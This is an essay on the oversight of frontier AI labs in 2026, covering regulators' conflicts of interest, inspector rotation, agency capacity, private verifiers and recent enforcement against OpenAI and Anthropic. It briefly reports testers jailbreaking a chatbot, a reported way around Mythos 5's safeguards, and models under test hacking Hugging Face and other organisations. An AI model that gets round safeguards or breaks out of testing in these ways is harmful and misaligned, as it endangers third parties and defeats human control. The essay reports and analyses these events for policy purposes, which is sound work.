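The American rule that bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their investments also covers companies with which they are negotiating for a job, so a tester who begins talks with a lab has to stop working on matters that affect that lab. The rule is useful but easy to avoid for a while, because an official can hope for a job for years before negotiating for one.

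American law lets officials who must sell shares in a lab because of a conflict of interest postpone the tax on the gain if they reinvest in suitable assets. A recruit who can't sell yet may have to stay out of matters involving the lab's rivals as well as the lab itself, since a large fine on one developer could raise the value of another.

Recusal, or staying out of a case over a conflict of interest, is more disruptive the more senior the official. A testing team can reassign one engineer, but if the head of an agency that oversees five labs has to avoid two of them, a deputy who wants the head's good opinion will make some of the agency's most important decisions. Mary Jo White's SEC had this problem in dozens of investigations. Legislators who want heads with industry experience could reduce the problem by choosing people who left their lab several years earlier, though in this field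 their experience would then be out of date.

### Moving inspectors around

Some regulators work inside the places they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant, where they can walk into the control room and see problems that no report would mention. Because they also see the same colleagues every day for years, the commission limits a posting at one plant to seven years. Federal bank supervisors similarly rotate the examiners in charge of large banks, usually after about five years.

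These limits make sense in theory, but the best evidence that changing examiners matters comes from a different arrangement. When state and federal supervisors took turns examining the same American banks, the federal supervisors were stricter. But the two groups worked for different agencies under different political pressures, whereas two colleagues from one office might repeat each other's mistakes.

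Rotation could still do more than a ban to counter the temptation of a lab job. An official who goes easy on a lab is more likely to be found out if a successor takes over its oversight. In the example above, where discovery would cost the official $1 million, the official no longer gains financially from leniency once the chance of discovery exceeds 10%. If a successor who repeats some of the tests can raise the chance that far, rotation has the same effect as a six-year ban without reducing the official's later pay.

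Moving testers between labs more often means the agency loses some knowledge. If a tester needs six months to learn how a lab trains and evaluates its models, learning takes up a quarter of a two-year posting but only about 7% of a seven-year one. But seven years is far too long for this industry. A tester assigned to a lab seven years ago would have started before ChatGPT existed and would have spent all that time working with one company's staff.

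Assigning testers in pairs would reduce the loss of knowledge when they rotate. With six testers and three labs, an agency could assign two to each lab for two years at a time and replace one of them every year, so that someone always knows the systems. After six years, the limit on an AI Office contract, each tester would have worked on all three labs. If a one-year ban covered only the lab a tester had worked on most recently, the tester could still join either of the other two. By then, at least one successor would have reviewed the same files.

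## Technical capacity: who can check what a lab says

Assigning testers in pairs and rotating them between labs only helps if they can tell whether a developer's claims are true. If they can't, their motives are likely to decide whether they believe the company or act on suspicion. Someone who hopes to work at the lab will find its account convincing, while pressure from angry legislators after a disaster will make the same account seem suspicious. An agency that can't check claims for itself can therefore be too lenient at some times and too harsh at others.

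The formula from the first section shows how much technical capacity matters. Suppose an agency checks one developer in three and fines any that fail its test. The test is correct with probability a, for violators and compliant developers alike, so a violator's chance of a fine is a/3 and a compliant developer's is (1 − a)/3. If the fine is €600 million, complying reduces a developer's expected fine by (2a − 1) × €200 million, which is the most it will pay to comply.

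| How often the test is right | Chance of a fine if it violates | Chance of a fine if it complies | Most it would pay to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | €0 |
| 60% | 20% | 13.3% | €40 million |
| 75% | 25% | 8.3% | €100 million |
| 90% | 30% | 3.3% | €160 million |

A test that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so it gives developers no reason to comply. They would still have none if the agency ignored the test and fined everyone it checked, or no one, because the fine would not depend on compliance. If compliance costs €100 million, the test has to be right more than 75% of the time to make complying worthwhile.

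### Which claims an outsider can test

Claims about a model's safeguards are the easiest to check, because a skilled team can attack the safeguards directly. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

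Prompting a finished model doesn't reveal much about how the lab trained it, how staff use it internally, or whether the lab followed its own safety framework. The New York Times reports that researchers at the AI Security Institute don't receive information about how the top models are trained. The institute says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if labs share some methods and withhold others, but either way the labs decide what to share.

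The hardest claim to check is that a developer's precautions are good enough. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI has begun to improve itself. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods later, with the companies it will measure. In a letter that the prime minister cited in November 2026, the British institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

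Even a highly capable and incorruptible official may be unable to prove that a risk assessment is inadequate. More staff would help develop the methods for doing so, but until those methods exist, enforcers will have a stronger case when they accuse a developer of breaking a specific promise.

### Three small agencies

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it penalise a developer? |
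|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Over 140, with 71 in the two enforcement units | Part of the European Commission's budget | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |
| CAISI | About 30 | About $15 million | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million (about $88 million) | No | No |

Published staff figures for the AI Office differ mainly because they count different things. The office has more than 140 people, many of whom do work other than enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules. One unit handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the safety unit, examines how risks from the most advanced models are managed.

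Counts of the safety unit differ slightly. The Commission told a member of parliament before August 2026 that the unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the number at 36. A few departures or a different treatment of temporary staff could explain the gap. The compliance unit has roughly 30 to 35 people. The 40 or so posts planned for 2027 would bring the two units to around 110 if nobody left. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office.

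CAISI's budget is $10 million from Congress plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer. The British institute has almost six times as much money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million for it, which would raise its budget by nearly half if spread over four years.

The difference seems to affect results. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies chose what to publish and CAISI was under orders to keep quiet.

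Of the three, the AI Office has the legal powers, but its safety unit is less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff. The British institute depends on the goodwill of both the labs and the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. For a few weeks the institute, one of the world's best-staffed testing bodies, risked having no new models to test, but the White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of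 AI models* (2026).

Good tests are also useless if the people in charge ignore the results. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted it in June, but Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision.

### Paying more for in-house experts

The simplest way for an agency to gain capacity is to hire better people and pay them more. American financial regulators have done this for decades. After the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress let the federal bank regulators set salaries outside the normal federal scale. About a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress gave it the same freedom. Fewer left after the change, though the stock-market slump had also reduced hiring on Wall Street.

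Higher pay didn't solve the problem permanently. The fall in retention that Lucca and colleagues found among bank regulators came mostly after Congress had exempted federal bank regulators from the federal pay scale. Private salaries in finance rose faster than public ones, as they have in AI.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in mid-2026, would have given CAISI special hiring powers and up to $100 million a year. CAISI now costs about $500,000 per employee, including all its spending on computing. At that rate, $100 million would pay for 200 people, or 40 for each of five leading labs.

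The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, left out the money and the hiring powers. A separate bill would establish CAISI in law, and a House committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under House rules, the bill could authorise only $20 million, enough for about 40 people. Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

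*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that Congress should start building federal expertise now, because an agency can't acquire it in the days or months after an emergency begins. That seems right even if the current Commerce Department isn't keen on regulation. Bullock concedes that its secretary has seemed sceptical about AI safety, but a later secretary would inherit the staff and the tests.

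A legal duty to evaluate models can also have little effect if the agency lacks the capacity to carry it out. OpenAI has proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. Khan explains that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. A legislature could then weaken the law without amending it, by freezing CAISI's budget. Anthropic has proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Developers would then have a reason to want the agency well funded, as drug companies do with the FDA.

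### Silicon Valley Bank and the experts who saw the problem

Well-paid experts may still fail to act. The Federal Reserve sets its own salaries and had supervised Silicon Valley Bank for years before the bank collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

Seven weeks later, the Fed published its official review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and that when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. When it collapsed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had lowered its rating in the summer of 2022, then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement that was still unfinished when the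 bank failed.

Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Their account fits blame avoidance and political control better than it fits the revolving door. Until the bank collapsed, delaying seemed safer than fighting a growing and popular bank.

Barr called for tougher capital rules and for supervisors to act faster. But in late 2025 his successor, Michelle Bowman, announced plans to cut the staff of the Fed's supervision division in Washington by about 30%.

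In 1991, Congress made intervention more automatic by requiring regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. This didn't help with Silicon Valley Bank, because accounting rules let the bank leave most of its bond losses out of its reported capital. An automatic trigger depends on accurate measurement, which is a serious difficulty for AI regulators because they don't yet have accepted measurements for the worst risks.

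They could set a deadline instead. If a developer hadn't fixed a serious flaw within, say, 60 days of an official finding, the AI Office would have to open proceedings or publish its reasons for not doing so. Officials might respond by recording fewer flaws as serious, so someone outside the team would have to review a sample of their files. But a rule like this would have made it much harder to let 31 findings pile up.

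### Evaluators stationed inside labs

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would put outside evaluators inside frontier labs. The draft SAFE AI Act would also station government evaluators there. They could read training records, watch how staff use unreleased models and ask an engineer why a test result had changed. Testers can't check a lab's claims about these things by prompting a finished model.

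Amodei's support is some evidence that at least one lab would cooperate. It also suggests that Anthropic expects to do well under such a system, perhaps better than its competitors. That doesn't make the idea bad, since such a law is supposed to give careful companies an advantage.

American aviation shows the risk of a regulator relying on a company's own employees for this work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing staff carry out many safety checks on its behalf, though Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. A little over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these Boeing employees. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

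In September 2020, the House transportation committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much, that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents who did these checks said they had felt undue pressure.

That December, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, barred companies from interfering with their work, and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in mid-air. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, told the Senate that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. He sent more inspectors into the factories.

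This history supports stationing government employees inside labs. They wouldn't depend on the lab for their salaries, and the FAA concluded that reviewing documents was a poor substitute for being there. But the House committee found that experts had been overruled, and an evaluator's report does little good if a manager in Washington can quietly set it aside. Evaluators should be able to record their disagreement where inspectors general and legislators can read it.

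Placing four evaluators at each of five labs would take 20 people, two-thirds of CAISI's present staff. With fewer, the evaluators would probably ask lab employees to run the tests and would then check the results themselves, which is close to what the FAA did with Boeing. Labs will also worry that an evaluator could take their secrets to a competitor, so the law would need confidentiality rules as well as the limits on later jobs and the rotation discussed in the previous section.

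### Verifiers whom the labs choose and pay

Private verifiers would let government use experts whom it can't afford to employ. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. In the version King describes, the requirement applies to companies that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development. The verifier would see the company's records and operations, and judge every six months whether the company's precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate. It would send its report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it.

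Smaller frontier developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending, would only need an auditor to confirm that they follow their own published framework. This is a much easier test, because an auditor could truthfully certify that a company follows its framework even if the framework commits it to almost nothing. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms.

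King also notices a gap in the thresholds. A research company could spend well over $10 billion and not need a verifier if it earned nothing, because the bill requires one only for companies with both high spending and high revenue.

King thinks competition would produce good verifiers because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one, but developers may also prefer one that finds nothing wrong. Under the Illinois law, too, the auditor's client is the company it audits. Bullock expects a race to the bottom among auditors there, since the law requires only "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted standards, and the state has no explicit power to write more detailed rules. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports the opposite worry from some in the industry, who object to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the earlier draft.

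Credit ratings are the best-known example of the race that Bullock fears. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could go elsewhere if they disliked a rating. SEC examiners found in 2008 that the agencies had too few staff for the volume of deals and managed their conflicts of interest badly. One analyst had written that their agency would rate a deal however badly it was structured. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it gave its top rating in 2006. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

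In 2010 Congress created an office at the SEC to examine credit rating agencies every year, and told regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. Congress also asked the SEC to study a system in which an independent board would assign each new security to an agency. The SEC delivered the study in 2012 but never adopted the system, and issuers still choose and pay most of the agencies that rate them.

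Assigning auditors to companies has worked elsewhere. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Measuring smoke is also far simpler than judging an AI lab's precautions. Still, the experiment is unusually direct evidence that auditors become more honest when the company can't choose or pay them.

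### Why private verifiers still need a strong public office

The Commerce Department could revoke a dishonest verifier's licence, but how well that threat works depends on how often the department would notice the dishonesty. For example, a verifier might make $4 million a year in profit from each of three labs. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points, it costs the verifier $1.2 million a year in expected profit. Losing the licence would cost it all $12 million a year. The threat therefore deters a soft report only if that report raises the chance of revocation by more than ten percentage points.

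To reach that figure, the government has to have its own engineers repeat some of the verifiers' work. That job would fall to the FRONTIER Act's new under secretary but, as the title of one critique puts it, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Licensing private experts reduces the number of public experts a country needs, but the public experts have to be just as good.

If the under secretary assigned verifiers at random and paid them from a levy on developers, a verifier would no longer lose a client by writing a harsh report, and even a small chance of losing its licence would be a reason to be honest. Supporters of competition between verifiers would object that assignment removes the reward for being fast and good. The department could keep some of that reward by assigning more work to verifiers whose findings its own staff could reproduce.

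The small number of labs also weakens the case for a private market in verification. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one that relies on a new industry of private assessors. Private verification makes more sense if many more companies start training frontier models, or if Congress refuses to pay for public testers.

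### An industry-funded body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, the private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public must join FINRA and pay fees. FINRA writes rules for these firms, examines them and can fine them, while the SEC approves the rules and hears appeals. FINRA's board has more public members than industry ones.

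An AI version of FINRA would solve the salary problem better than any plan that depends on Congress, because FINRA doesn't follow federal pay scales or need a yearly vote on its budget. If five labs each paid $40 million a year, the AI version would have $200 million, more than 13 times CAISI's budget.

However, FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so it can risk antagonizing any one of them. An AI body with five members would get a fifth of its money from each, and two or three of them together could threaten to campaign for its abolition. A compulsory levy set by law would protect the body if a member withheld its fees, but members could still lobby to change the law.

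FINRA's record is mixed. A committee of its board reported in 2009 that its predecessor had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's fraud from several sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff didn't pursue them properly, partly because they doubted that the products fell under their rules. The SEC had missed the fraud too, so the failure doesn't show that private regulators are worse than public ones. FINRA responded by creating a fraud-detection office and giving its examiners more training.

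American courts may also limit what such a body could do. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution restricts the handing of government power to private organisations. An AI body could probably test models and recommend penalties, but a public official would have to be able to review its most severe decisions before they took effect. That official would need staff who could judge whether the tests were sound.

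## How enforcement powers have been used against AI labs so far

In its first four months of enforcing the AI Act, the European Commission sent questions to more than 30 developers and doesn't seem to have fined any of them. The US government has no comparable law, yet in June 2026 it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market within a day. There are too few cases to measure officials' bias, and several are unfinished. But labs will use them to judge what officials punish and how much warning they give.

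| Action | Legal basis | Who decided | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU information requests, August and October 2026 | AI Act | AI Office | OpenAI and Anthropic replied |
| Export order against Anthropic, June 2026 | Export-control regulations | Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Withdrew two models for all users |
| Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | None, because it was a request | White House | Complied, but objected |
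| "Supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic, early 2026 | Federal procurement law | Pete Hegseth, secretary of war | Sued, and won in one court |
| FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | FTC Act | FTC, chaired by Andrew Ferguson | OpenAI promised to cooperate |

### Questions from Brussels

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expected developers to have their documents ready, and it put extra questions to those with the most advanced models. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblower reports, which may include information that a lab's managers wouldn't share.

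The requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said some developers did not receive one because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). A critic could call that favouritism, since the best-connected labs may have escaped a formal demand, but those labs may already have handed over documents.

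Later events favour the innocent explanation. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models being tested had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and three other outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

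The Commission had already changed its public tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that Brussels had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

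A spokesman can easily threaten a recall, but this threat didn't fit the incidents very well. A recall takes a model off the EU market, which does nothing about a model that a lab is still testing in-house. The Commission could press the more specific question of whether OpenAI had reported another incident involving its agents on time. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a late report is much easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment. OpenAI had filed a report on that incident, but Regnier wouldn't say when it arrived. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

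So far the EU seems to have acted cautiously, then reacted to bad publicity. Officials who fear blame would behave this way, because the hacking made leniency visible. But officials who didn't care about criticism might also have started with questions and asked harder ones when the first answers were inadequate. The European Commission says it called a special meeting of its scientific panel in October to discuss loss of control over models, which suggests it wanted expert advice before acting.

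### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers therefore doubt the Commission can punish a lab for what its models did during tests.

The Commission may have an answer to the exclusion. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of the exclusion might also help the Commission a little. The exclusion applies only before release, so it matters whether each model was already on sale when the lab tested it. It also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and a court might not extend it to an accidental escape.

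On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. If it never opens a case, labs will reasonably conclude that the Act barely covers the stage at which the incidents happened. If it opens a case and loses in court, the ruling will confirm that limit, but legislators will then know what to amend.

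### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered the company's own foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

The administration feared that China could get access to Mythos 5. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, says Amazon had reportedly told officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem.

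The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Lawfare describes this as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The Harvard Law Review points out that it is still unsettled whether a model "exports" anything when it answers a foreigner's question. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later.

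Anthropic said the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The company agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the statement.

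Tech Policy Press reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed what he called "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 because he had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. He lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and the models were available again on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the reversal as one in a series of changes of mind about how to control frontier AI.

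The ban looks like overreach in its method, though a defender could say that officials faced a possible emergency, used the only tool they had and backed down quickly once the danger had passed. President Trump had recently signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the ban amounted to mandatory licensing with even less process. A lawyer quoted by Gizmodo said export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". The ban also gave other labs no idea what to do differently, because Anthropic hadn't broken any published rule about safeguards.

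The motives for the Mythos ban are harder to judge. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that some observers suspected revenge for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, and that Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the administration, wondered whether the White House was using the law as a weapon. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Lutnick had been out of favour at the White House and that the ban put him "back in the game". A senior official praised him for "fixing a problem". This is evidence that a dramatic intervention can help the career of the official who makes it, but not that Lutnick acted for that reason.

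Whatever the motive, the ban was expensive. If two models bring in a quarter of the turnover of the lab in the earlier example, which has a turnover of €20 billion, losing them for 19 days would cost it about €260 million in sales. That is far more than the maximum fine for a single violation under any of the state laws, and the lab would lose it without any finding of wrongdoing. The ban may also have longer-lasting costs. An industry source told Axios that foreign customers will find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

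### A request to OpenAI and a label for Anthropic

Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said the approach was not sustainable, Gold reports, and it later released the model widely. In August the Center for American Progress described the government's system for reviewing new models as "voluntary" in name only.

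A request is easier to withdraw than a ban, and this one may have been sensible. But it gives a judge no order to review. A lab that knows how fast the government can shut down a product will also find it hard to refuse, so officials can get what they want without showing they have the power to demand it.

The "supply-chain risk" label arose from a contract dispute with the Pentagon, in which Anthropic insisted on terms that ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon then applied the label, which no American company had received before, according to the R Street Institute. Anthropic went to court, and by August a federal court had ruled that the label must be removed, though a related case was still pending, Gold reports.

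Few people would have objected if the Pentagon had simply ended the contract, since a government may choose its suppliers. The label went further because it discourages military contractors from using Anthropic's products. This is the clearest example of political direction among the American cases. Anthropic worked closely with the White House while it was suing, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a security threat, so it is doubtful that the label ever reflected a real danger. Other labs learned that the government can penalize them for keeping a promise about how their models may be used.

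### Consumer-protection cases and California's unused law

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also plans to make executives testify, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agency's general power over unfair or deceptive conduct doesn't depend on any AI law.

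The FTC's account of when its investigation began is confusing. A senior official said that Ferguson, the chair, opened it "a few weeks" before the end of September, but also that he opened it before the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). An investigation that began before the incident is less likely to be a reaction to the headlines.

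Political direction is possible here too, because Ferguson co-chairs the president's AI task force and the president can now dismiss him at will. But the investigation became public a day after Trump hosted the labs' leaders at the White House and backed self-regulation. Either Ferguson acted on his own judgement or the White House wanted to both encourage and frighten the labs.

The states have also mostly used older laws. In June, a group of them began investigating whether OpenAI had harmed users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Eight states sued the company under consumer-protection law on the day the FTC sent its demands.

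In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the group had misread the framework. No public case under SB 53 seems to have followed. Outsiders can't tell whether the attorney general investigated the complaint and found no violation or never investigated it.

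This is only weak evidence for the earlier prediction that attorneys general would prefer cases about harm to ordinary users, because consumer law covers injuries that SB 53 was never meant to address.

### Penalty guidelines

Better officials might have handled the June ban better, but procedural rules, such as a published method for calculating fines, can restrain whoever is in charge.

The Commission has had a formula for setting fines in competition cases since 2006. It starts with up to 30% of the company's yearly sales of the product concerned and multiplies that by the number of years the violation lasted. The AI Act only tells the Commission to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and what the developer had committed to do, so an official could defend almost any fine between zero and the maximum.

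Guidelines for setting fines reduce errors in both directions, because colleagues and judges can see when an official departs from the method, whether by halving a fine to please a possible employer or doubling it to get a headline. Once they exist, guidelines take little time to apply. Their main drawback is that a lab can work out in advance what a violation will cost and may decide it is worth paying.

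Guidelines on fines can also encourage labs to report their own accidents, which matters because the EU inquiry concerns incidents that the labs themselves disclosed. Suppose the standard fine for letting a model escape is €200 million, and a concealed escape has a 40% chance of being discovered. Concealment costs the lab €80 million on average, so the lab has a financial reason to report only if reporting cuts the fine by more than 60%. If the guidelines doubled the fine for concealed escapes, concealment would cost €160 million on average, and a discount of just over 20% would be enough.

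### Deadlines and written reasons

Deadlines help prevent leniency, because the easiest way for a regulator to favour a lab is to delay its case. The Commission's procedural rules limit a developer's reply to 50 pages and let the Commission ignore a late one. They set no deadline for the Commission to decide whether to open a case or to finish it, apart from the limitation period of at least five years. A rule could give the Commission six months after a developer's reply to open proceedings or drop the matter.

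To meet the deadline, officials might settle for narrow findings, as they might under the new GDPR deadlines. Labs could also use up the time by answering slowly or sending the office more documents than it can review, so the deadline should be suspended until the lab has answered properly.

Requiring officials to give written reasons for imposing or dropping a measure helps prevent both overreach and leniency. The European Commission's rules allow it to close formal proceedings only by a decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must let that company comment first. It can later reopen the case if its decision relied on misleading information or if the developer breaks its commitments.

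But these rules don't apply to a matter that ends before formal proceedings begin. The AI Office could read a lab's answers, decide to do nothing and never explain why. A short public note on each closed inquiry would make favours harder to hide. An official would need perhaps a few days to write the note, and longer if the lab argued over what was confidential.

In an emergency, a regulator can issue an order before explaining it. If the Commerce Department had been required to give Anthropic a detailed explanation within a week, the company could have fixed the problem or shown that it was minor.

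### Court review

As the HPE case showed, courts guard against overreach much better than against leniency. They are also slow. Anthropic waited months for a ruling on the supply-chain label, while the export ban ended after 19 days, before any court had tested it. This government or a later one could therefore use the same power again without knowing whether it is legal.

Court review can also make enforcement more lenient by delaying it, as it has with Ireland's uncollected data-protection fines. The Commission is in a better position because, under the EU treaties, a company that challenges a decision must normally obey it unless the court suspends it. In competition cases, companies that appeal usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, which removes most of the benefit of appealing just to delay payment. A company that wins still gets its money back.

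### A ladder of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators should start with persuasion and become tougher only if a company doesn't cooperate. They pictured the sanctions as a pyramid. Most cases would end at the base with advice or a warning, fewer would reach fines, and hardly any would reach the top, where the company loses its licence. They argued that persuasion works better when the company knows tougher sanctions can follow.

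This approach helps with both errors. A lab that made an honest mistake can correct it before being punished. Officials facing a stubborn lab have options between doing nothing and doing something drastic. Without those options, timid officials often do nothing.

The EU's system follows the model closely, escalating from dialogues, which the European Commission prefers, to fines and a recall. California has few options between a warning and a fine, and the fine is too small to worry a large developer. The US government started with the export ban, which is near the top of the model's range of sanctions.

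If each of five enforcement steps takes four months, an agency needs 20 months to finish all five, by which time the lab will probably have replaced the model. The Commission can skip steps in an emergency, but a lab that cooperates just enough at each stage may never give it a good reason to. The last step, a recall, would hurt every business that had built on the model, and the lab may doubt that any politician would approve it.

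Officials can quietly fail to escalate enforcement at every step. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues with developers produce only vague assurances, developers will draw "the obvious conclusion" about the AI Office's willingness to confront them. Ayres and Braithwaite saw that long, friendly contact between regulators and firms could lead to capture. They proposed giving a third party, such as a consumer or environmental group, the same information as the regulator and the power to take action itself. For frontier AI, the group would need security clearance and staff who understand the tests, and the labs would object strongly to sharing secrets with it.

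### Binding commitments

Binding commitments can save the Commission a lot of time, as it found under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards scheme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made the promise binding 105 days after opening the case. The Commission's case against the social network X took almost two years and ended in a €120 million fine.

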